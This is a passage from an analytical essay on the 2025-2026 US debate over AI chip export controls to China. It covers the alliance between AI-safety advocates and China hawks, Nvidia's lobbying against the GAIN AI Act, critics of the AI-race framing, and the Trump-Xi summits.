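Cass and Carson then wrote jointly to the Senate on 9 September, asking senators to keep the GAIN AI Act in the yearly defence bill. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published, they argued almost entirely from scarcity. Nvidia had said publicly that supply was not a problem, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told shareholders in August that "Everything's sold out". Cass and Carson added that if Nvidia did have chips to spare, the bill would cost it nothing, since it could serve American customers first and sell the rest abroad. This is a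 good argument against Nvidia's complaint, but it also supports letting China buy advanced chips once Americans have enough, which would help neither a hawk worried about the Chinese army nor an advocate who wants to preserve a lead.

Much of the July group reunited at the end of October, the week Trump discussed chip sales with Xi. Pottinger, Feith, Cass and Carson signed another letter for the GAIN AI Act, this time with Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*). The following January, Mast listed ARI, American Compass and FDD Action, a lobbying group linked to FDD, among the supporters of his bill (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). That list is weaker evidence of cooperation than a joint letter, because each group could have endorsed the bill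 separately.

In April 2026, ARI independently lobbied the White House science office by letter. PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported that on 23 April Michael Kratsios, the office's director, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation. Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, wrote to him the following Monday. According to Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China* (2026), Gastfriend argued that a government serious about stopping distillation must also restrict the chips that Chinese companies use to copy American models and to train their own on the results.

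Gastfriend had tied ARI's existing request to a concern that the White House had just expressed. Defense One noted that fewer chips could slow Chinese developers but would probably not stop distillation. In the passages it quoted, Gastfriend did not mention catastrophic risk.

In June 2026 the hawks took the lead, when FDD Action organised a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress (FDD Action, *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Gastfriend signed it, alongside staff from Heritage, Hudson and the American Enterprise Institute. Seven of the 22 signatories had also signed the July 2025 letter.

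FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) asks Congress for five measures: congressional review of chip exports, limits on remote access, location checks on chips, tighter controls on chipmaking tools, and penalties for distillation. Amodei made much the same requests in November. The reasons given in the FDD Action request, however, all concern competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The signatories warned against exporting anything that adversaries could use "to kill Americans" and described the American lead as "real but fragile".

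None of the letters of April, July and September 2025 or June 2026 mentions catastrophic risk from AI or any danger from American AI. An official who read all four would learn why ARI wanted to keep chips from China, but not about the concern that sets safety advocates apart from hawks. Any influence ARI gained through the letters was over chips, and nothing in them prepared Lutnick or the Senate for a request to restrain American companies.

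This doesn't mean ARI was hiding its real motives. Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army, was using this language before the coalition existed. When the Biden administration issued its diffusion rule in January 2025, he said that "we have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI", according to ARI. He may well believe both that China's military should not have these chips and that advanced AI is dangerous no matter who has it.

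### Fellowships and funders

The best-documented staffing link is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. It has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, the funder run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, which the couple also run, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

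Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. The Heritage Foundation also took Horizon fellows. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another worked at BIS, where he studied whether controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

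Banks had a Horizon fellow too. During the fellowship, his office drafted letters with Warren's office about Nvidia's relationship with China, and he then introduced the GAIN AI Act. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but the office did not answer. Horizon replied that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions", that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that the host office directs each fellow's work. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

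A funder concerned about AI risk thus helped pay for staff in the offices of leading hawks. This doesn't show that the staff wrote the hawks' policies, and Banks had his own reasons to oppose chip sales. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could work on policies in which their funders had a stake.

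Similar suspicions date from the Biden administration. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) claimed that the October 2022 controls showed every sign of having been directed by CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. Its evidence was that some White House officials had worked at CSET and written there about using export controls to slow China's progress. That makes CSET's influence likely, but the officials could have held the same views without its funders. The evidence about the RAND Corporation, a research organisation led by CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, is more direct. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", although the head of a think tank has an obvious interest in claiming influence.

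By contrast, ARI co-founder Gastfriend told Semafor in 2023 that he was paying for the whole project himself. The article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, also traced the money behind another new group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, to Rethink Priorities. That think tank, which is linked to effective altruism, had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance.

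## Why Nvidia and the White House technology advisers opposed controls

Nvidia and its allies in the White House thought banning chip sales would strengthen Huawei without stopping Chinese AI. Like the hawks, they wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they argued that a country has more power over a rival that builds on its technology than over one that has learned to do without it.

### The dependence argument

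The argument relies on software as much as on chips. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's programming tools, and developers in China have written years of code for it. Huawei offers a rival platform called CANN. A company that can still buy from Nvidia has little reason to switch to Huawei's chips, because it would have to adapt and retest its code and work with tools that fewer people have used.

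A ban removes that choice. Chinese developers then buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips, and their engineers find the faults in CANN and write the tools it lacks. Each company that switches makes switching easier for the next. Huawei gets all this without having to beat Nvidia, its strongest competitor, because American law keeps Nvidia out of the Chinese market. Eventually Huawei may make enough chips to export them, and developers in other countries could come to depend on Chinese technology too.

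If American companies keep selling, Huawei loses its best customers and Nvidia earns more money for research. Washington could also threaten to cut off supply in a later dispute. Rhodium Group describes this last hope as a bet that China's dependence will turn into strategic leverage. The ideal chip to sell would be good enough to stop Chinese developers from switching, but weaker than the chips American companies use. The H200, which Nvidia launched in 2023, roughly fits that description.

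Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued against chip export controls to US lawmakers in May 2025. "If we step back, others will step in," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*, and he predicted that AI would fragment "technologically, economically, and ideologically". In written answers to a House panel, Nvidia (2025) said it wanted companies and countries worldwide to use "the U.S. technology stack", a phrase Lutnick also used.

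David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made much the same argument inside the government. He and his colleagues wanted to allow as many sales as possible to keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips, according to the Washington Post opinion piece *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. Sacks still held the post in January 2026, when the administration defended H200 sales by arguing that they would discourage Huawei from trying harder to catch up.

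### The evidence about Huawei and Beijing

Good evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were all using them in 2025, and in November 2026 many Chinese operators still preferred them for their performance and reliability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, expected Chinese companies to manage for six to twelve months on the H20s and H200s they already had. Training the next generation of models would be harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months, he said in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

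The evidence that Huawei was about to take over the market is weaker. In 2025 Nvidia gave the administration a report warning that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out of China. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) found that the report gave no timeframe and did not account for the difference in performance between the two companies' chips. Nvidia predicted that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025, while Lutnick told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced ones. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, calculated that even 800,000 units of one of Huawei's best chips would have provided 5.3 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year.

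McGuire's figure is a good answer to Nvidia's suggestion that Huawei could meet global demand, but it only partly answers the argument about a protected home market, because Huawei can win over Chinese developers without matching Nvidia's output. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already ran well on domestic hardware.

Supporters of controls mainly reply, as the hawks do, that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. Chinese policy already favours domestic technology and restricts foreign companies as Chinese ones improve. Pottinger called the idea that sales would hold Huawei back a "fantasy", according to The Telegraph India's *US lawmakers question Trump’s decision to allow Nvidia to sell AI chips*. The week BIS issued its H200 rule, Chinese customs told its agents not to let H200s into the country.

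The Chinese customs order partly supports Nvidia's argument. Beijing would have had little reason to keep out H200s unless it expected Chinese companies to choose them over Huawei's chips. But the order also shows why the policy may fail, since a government that regards dependence as a danger can refuse American chips, or admit only as many as it needs while its own industry grows.

Using the leverage would also be difficult, because cutting off supplies would push customers towards Huawei, which the sales were supposed to prevent. Chinese buyers already expect a cutoff, so they have a reason to prepare a replacement even while they buy. Speaking about American controls, Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told the Global Times, "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses."

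Rhodium Group's estimates allow a rough comparison of the two policies. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. The US advantage in compute in 2030 would then be fivefold if Chinese chipmakers struggled to expand and threefold if they did well. Under strict enforcement, the advantage would be seventeenfold and fivefold respectively, so strict enforcement looks better either way.

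Nvidia would object that the policy itself affects how well Chinese chipmakers do. But even if strict controls made them succeed and continued access made them struggle, the United States would have the same fivefold advantage in compute under both policies. Access would still leave more of China's compute under American control, which matters if Washington would ever use that control.

### The "doomer" campaign

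In September 2025, Nvidia began a public campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. The company claimed that the bill solved a problem that didn't exist and that its supporters were spreading false fears.

Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others. The United States was its largest market, and American companies accounted for 49.9 percent of its sales in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*. Huang's own statement that everything was sold out gave Cass and Carson a strong reply. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reported a critic's point that H20s use the same components and factories as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could in theory make more Blackwells for Americans instead.

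However, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that her company had been short of "the space or the power" for chips, not the chips themselves. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* cited her remark to argue against the bill. Huang and Hood could both be right, since Nvidia might sell every chip it makes while one of its richest customers waits for electricity. A startup without Microsoft's buying power might still have trouble getting chips.

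Nvidia also targeted the bill's supporters in its lobbying, presenting a Republican senator's amendment as left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers". The term mocks people who think AI could destroy humanity, and people often apply it to effective altruists. The campaign's best-known phrase, "doomer science fiction", described not the bill but Biden's AI diffusion rule, which Nvidia said nobody should revive. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* reported that the company also accused "pundits" of feeding "fake news to Congress" to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan.

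This line of attack made sense because many Republicans already distrusted AI safety as a cause. Nvidia was also right that groups worried about AI risk, such as ARI, were helping the bill. But a hawk could support the whole bill without sharing those groups' worries about AI.

The bill's supporters answered mostly with the slogan "America First". Banks said he didn't know how anybody could oppose his proposal. Carson compared advanced chips to a jet engine for the American AI industry, and ARI's *Letter to Congress* (2025) described the bill as "pro-innovation" and "market-based". None of these answers defended the people Nvidia was calling doomers. That was probably good tactics, but it didn't improve Republicans' opinion of AI safety.

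Nvidia's campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded the Senate. Transformer reported that Sacks was pressing lawmakers to remove the bill before the Senate voted, but the Senate passed it in October as part of the annual defence bill.

The White House then worked to keep the measure out of the final version. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which cited four people familiar with the matter, Sacks led the effort and had won the backing of the White House legislative affairs office by 19 November. Administration officials called House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other lawmakers to ask them to oppose the bill. Amazon and Microsoft had welcomed changes to it, so Nvidia was not speaking for all the large technology companies.

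TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang met Trump and members of Congress in early December to argue against the bill, and that lawmakers dropped it. The timing suggests that pressure from the White House mattered, and perhaps Huang's visit did too. No report shows that the "doomer" label changed any senator's or official's position, and Sacks believed in the dependence argument anyway.

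Huang's private lobbying is better documented. Axios reported that he had convinced important officials that it was good for an American company to serve China. The Wire China attributed the decision to allow H200 sales to both the report about Huawei and Huang's personal diplomacy. But officials disagreed over his request that Trump raise chip sales with Xi, and the administration rejected it. He also did not persuade the House as a whole. In Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), one person could not recall hearing any support in the House for the administration's chip export policy.

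### Who stood to make money

Nvidia had a large financial interest in selling to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the company took a $5.5 billion charge in April 2025 after the administration restricted the H20. By that autumn, Nvidia stood to sell up to $50 billion of AI chips to China over the next year.

Nvidia's sales to China were far smaller. In August 2026 it said its revenue from chips for Chinese data centres was near zero. It shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, to China in its fiscal third quarter. Nvidia also profited when data centres in Southeast Asia bought its chips and rented them to Chinese companies. In July it had warned that a proposal to restrict this trade could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

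Huang also spent money on his relationship with Trump. He told senators in December 2026 that he had given $25 million towards the president's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). At the hearing, Warren accused him of boosting profits by putting national security at risk. The payments probably helped him get Trump to listen, although they aren't evidence that Trump allowed any particular sale in return.

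Sacks made a similar charge against Anthropic. In May 2025, while advising the White House, he said on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry but that Anthropic exaggerated it and had "an agenda". In October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its competitors.

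Chip controls could help Anthropic fairly directly. Anthropic sells access to Claude, which competes with the open-weight models that Chinese developers release for anyone to download and adapt. With fewer chips, those developers would find it harder to keep up. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* observed that Amodei needs Claude to be so much better than its rivals that customers will pay far more for it. It also noted that Nvidia gains when Anthropic has many rivals, because they all need chips. Huang's support for open models is therefore also good for his business.

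Anthropic's record doesn't fit the charge very well. The company turned away Chinese-owned customers and postponed training its next leading model, and both decisions put it at some disadvantage. Amodei also wants a law that would slow Anthropic down along with everyone else. Sacks could correctly reply that a rich company copes with regulation more easily than a startup does, but a company that only wanted to hold back its Chinese competitors could ask for chip controls without asking for limits on itself.

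Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for diverting chips to China. On the next day's podcast, his co-hosts showed Sacks, by then co-chairman of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a post claiming that "safetyist" chat groups were celebrating. Sacks replied that these groups were "deeply aligned with Anthropic, who's been funding all of them for years", and pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. He said open-source AI had lost its main funder in Huang, so he could see why the groups were jubilant.

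Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks, carried these remarks. It also mentioned $40 million that Anthropic had given to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and chip controls. Anthropic says the group can't use the money to influence elections. The donation is evidence that Anthropic pays for advocacy in favour of controls, but it is far from showing that Anthropic funds "all of them". Horizon, for example, started with money from Open Philanthropy.

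Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic or any safety group had forced Huang out. Another host, Jason Calacanis, suspected a fight within the administration and found it "a bit farcical" to blame Anthropic, which needs Nvidia's chips too. Any victory for the safety groups was brief, because Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November with Trump's support.

### Nvidia's change of position in November 2026

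On 30 November, the day before House committees questioned Huang, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to check where their chips were. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. They must use Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that confirms the identity and location of each chip so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer.

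Nvidia's statements about Congress were a bigger change. The company supported writing the new Commerce Department rule on remote access into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Nvidia also said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips companies could sell to "countries of concern" and how many. A year earlier, it had been fighting to stop Congress from making those decisions.

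The location checks were less of a change. Nvidia had launched its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025, and it already covered more than 100,000 processors. Tom's Hardware reported that, before the announcement, Nvidia was telling cloud partners they had to join Fleet Intelligence and provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients to keep their official status. A partner could meet the 51 percent requirement while providing almost half its services to Chinese companies.

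A location check doesn't have to let anyone turn a chip off, so Nvidia also didn't have to give up its opposition to "kill switches and backdoors" in its chips, which its chief security officer had called a gift to hackers.

Nvidia had good reason to look cooperative that week because members of both parties wanted to attach chip restrictions to the defence bill. One proposal would force chipmakers to track their products. The Standard noted that Nvidia's own tracking requirement might ease some of the lawmakers' concerns.

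At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Mast had already accused him of "a willful blindness" after the House interview, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that in November 2025 he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. At the hearing, he admitted that smugglers had got some in.

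Huang stood by the dependence argument, telling the senators that the United States would be best served if AI development worldwide continued to rely on American technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips Are Being Smuggled*.

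## Why some people worried about AI risk reject the alliance

Nvidia opposed chip controls without sharing the safety advocates' fears about AI. Other critics share those fears but think the advocates chose the wrong allies. They argue that talk of beating China speeds up American developers and helps them avoid regulation. Some add that chip controls make Beijing less willing to agree to limits on AI. Critics also worry that the advocates' hawkish partners won't support them when they later want limits on American companies. Most of these critics object to the idea of a race more than to the controls.

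### How companies use the race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a US-China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the story could come true, because China may start racing if enough Americans act as though it already is. He concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race that does exist is mostly among American companies.

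Talk of an AI race can do harm even if China isn't racing. The academic paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* treats such talk and an actual race as separate sources of risk, since either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, collects examples of companies using China to argue against regulation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described the method: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released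 powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, and cited competition with China as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

These examples show that companies use the argument, but not how often it works, because the same companies also had plenty of money and other arguments. Safety advocates also didn't start the argument. Zuckerberg was warning about China seven years before ARI and the hawks signed their first joint letter.

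Some people worried about AI risk did help spread the story. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a strategy in which allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping important chips from their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Funding also overlaps across the debate. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND and is Transformer's main funder.

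### Whether China is racing

In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the influential claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely found that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommended an American race to build it. He argued that the commission had given no evidence that China was racing, though he didn't claim that it wasn't.

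Transformer found some evidence that Beijing has priorities other than AGI. AI+, China's main plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't gathered the country's compute into one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

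China's restraint might also be partly a result of the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. A supporter of the controls could fairly take this as a sign that the controls are working, and expect Chinese developers to become more ambitious if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

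### The dangers of trying to win

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments act rationally to survive, the United States would want to build it first. But China would know that losing could threaten its survival, which would give it a reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it was finished. Speed would also make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and a government that won would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

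Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily attack another nuclear power over software, but they think the risk would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They worry more that competition would leave less time and money for making AI safe, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

The advocates' main reply is that American developers can slow down only if China is slowed too. Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in 2024, when he proposed that the United States build a lead and use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the government would want to use the lead that way. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right aims.

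Whether the advocates' reply succeeds also depends on how much of a slowdown they want. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, and might even help. If so, Congress could require safety testing now without first tightening chip controls. The claim that China must be slowed first is therefore much stronger for the long slowdown Amodei hopes for than for most of the rules companies have fought by citing China.

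### Which critics oppose the controls themselves

Lovely criticised the commission's case for a race but not chip controls. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue against racing to superintelligence, but a government could decline to race and still refuse to sell chips. Rendall and colleagues cite the approval of H200 sales as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors include export controls among the policies that people have used the race story to promote, but their criticism is of the story itself.

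Others do criticise the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls and would do better to regulate the technology at home. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls the chip restrictions a significant escalation from tariffs because they directly impede China's access to technology. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a position in between, proposing to keep the controls but add limits based on training compute and checks on who can use frontier models through the cloud.

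Some opponents of the controls have reasons unrelated to AI risk. Wilkins (2026) regards them as a defence of American economic dominance in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*. Some people who take superintelligence seriously also have doubts about the controls. After Trump approved H200 sales, alesziegler, a user of an effective altruism forum, wrote that the arguments that this was bad for humanity "just don't make sense", but stressed that he wasn't at all confident.

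People who want an international agreement could reasonably take either side. Rendall and colleagues name the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and the AI Futures Project among those who have proposed international restrictions or a moratorium. Restricting chipmaking tools could make such an agreement easier to verify, but the agreement would also need China's consent, which the critics think controls make harder to get.

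### Whether controls make Beijing less willing to agree

The researcher Zilan Qian argued that Americans should stop calling export controls AI safety. According to Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her essay, she described American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese people or assumed that Chinese people would support it. Qian thinks conflating the two makes it harder to work with Chinese counterparts on other dangers from AI.

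Describing AI as a race can cause similar problems inside China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The participant was objecting to the plan's language, which Washington could change without selling China any chips.

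China may also retaliate. Palladium notes that China answered earlier American restrictions by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

Silicon Ranch, whose author works on export controls, replies that the United States can restrict chips and still cooperate on safety. Different organisations usually do the two jobs: RAND studies controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. Some cooperation has succeeded while the controls were in force. Silicon Ranch acknowledges that controls hinder cooperation somewhat, and suggests banning chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power,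 with monitoring for dangerous uses. Amodei wants to end Chinese companies' access to rented computing power.

Other advocates go further and argue that a country with fewer chips has more reason to bargain. Beijing might accept limits on AI in return for chips, or, if it expected to lose a race, it might welcome an agreement that held back the leader. Amodei wants to coordinate with China without relaxing the controls, so he has no chips to offer and is relying on Beijing's fear of losing.

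Amodei is right only if Chinese leaders believe that powerful AI will decide who dominates and that they can't make enough chips to catch up soon, and also trust the United States to keep its side of an agreement. The critics' case depends on Chinese leaders caring less about superintelligence than about whether Washington is trying to hold China down. They would then have little interest in overtaking a United States that slowed down, and might accept safety rules that required little sacrifice if the controls hadn't convinced them that such rules were a trick.

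Fear of losing a race to superintelligence won't persuade Beijing to negotiate if it sees AI mainly as a tool for economic growth. But if Beijing does want superintelligence, lifting the controls to improve relations would help it get there.

### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced, among other things, an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

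The Washington summit on 25 September ended without a binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to continue an AI dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Trump said he would leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Trump wasn't asking for limits, so the lack of them is poor evidence that chip controls had discouraged Beijing from accepting limits.

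November was a better test, because the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access only days before the Shenzhen meeting. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. That week the United States and nine partners also signed a pact to protect AI supply chains, at an event convened by Helberg, by then a senior State Department official. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded that countries should not be "forming exclusive groupings", according to Tseng.

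Beijing did not call off the meeting. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, and they talked for about an hour on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese account included a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is a financial news aggregator and didn't explain what the guardrails were, so its claim is weak evidence of an actual limit.

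Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips, Head Topics noted, and the White House was slow to publish its own account. The leaders may have discussed chips in private, but neither government announced a trade of chips for limits on AI. Xi seemed to allude to the controls when he said the two countries should manage disagreements they couldn't resolve immediately and keep them from escalating.

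These events count against the simplest form of the cooperation objection, that new controls will end the talks, and give the advocates' reply some support. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and so had a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. But that is a reason to bargain over export controls, which Beijing could do without accepting any limit on its own AI. Beijing also had other leverage, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

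Beijing has shown little public enthusiasm for slowing AI down. By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Futurism had run a headline saying that the Chinese government had dismissed technology billionaires' calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering". This is a problem for Amodei, whose plan ends in coordination with Beijing, and for anyone who thinks the controls are the main obstacle to an agreement. The administration had been willing to license H200 sales since January, yet by the end of September Beijing had agreed only to dialogue.

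Diplomacy affected the controls. US media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, according to Head Topics. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Advocates who want both talks and strict controls therefore face the risk that the president will relax the controls to keep the talks friendly.

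A modest agreement might avoid chips altogether. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposed in July that the two governments begin by sharing information about AI risks and how to test for them, without expecting an agreement at first. Later, independent auditors could test every Chinese and American model for its potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or to escape human control. Chinese developers could submit their models for testing regardless of which chips they had used. Limits on training would be harder to separate from the dispute over chips, because they concern how much compute each country may use.

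### Partners for limits at home

The critics mostly imply that an alliance with China hawks will leave safety advocates without partners when they seek limits on American companies. An Axios conference in September 2025 illustrated the danger. Amodei said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States had to put beating China ahead of efforts to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Cruz had also opposed some chip controls under Biden, so the advocates had hardly lost him as an ally. But anyone who accepted Amodei's account of the stakes could have found Cruz's conclusion natural.

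Rivalry also makes cooperation with Beijing look disloyal. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reported that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Amodei's proposals for coordination with China could be attacked in the same way.

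Advocates can answer that hawks resist limits at home because they fear China will overtake the United States, and that chip controls reduce this fear. This might persuade a hawk who mainly wants security, but it won't work on one who, like Mast, thinks every increase in the American lead makes the next one easier.

Bessent's later conduct is somewhat encouraging for the advocates. Soon after his remark about global standards, the Wall Street Journal reported that he would lead possible AI talks with China. Head Topics reported that in November he was frustrated by how long the Commerce Department was taking to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips. Like ARI, he was evidently willing to talk to Beijing while keeping chips from it, but neither policy required him to support limits on American developers.

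## From the AI diffusion rule to the November 2026 rule on remote access

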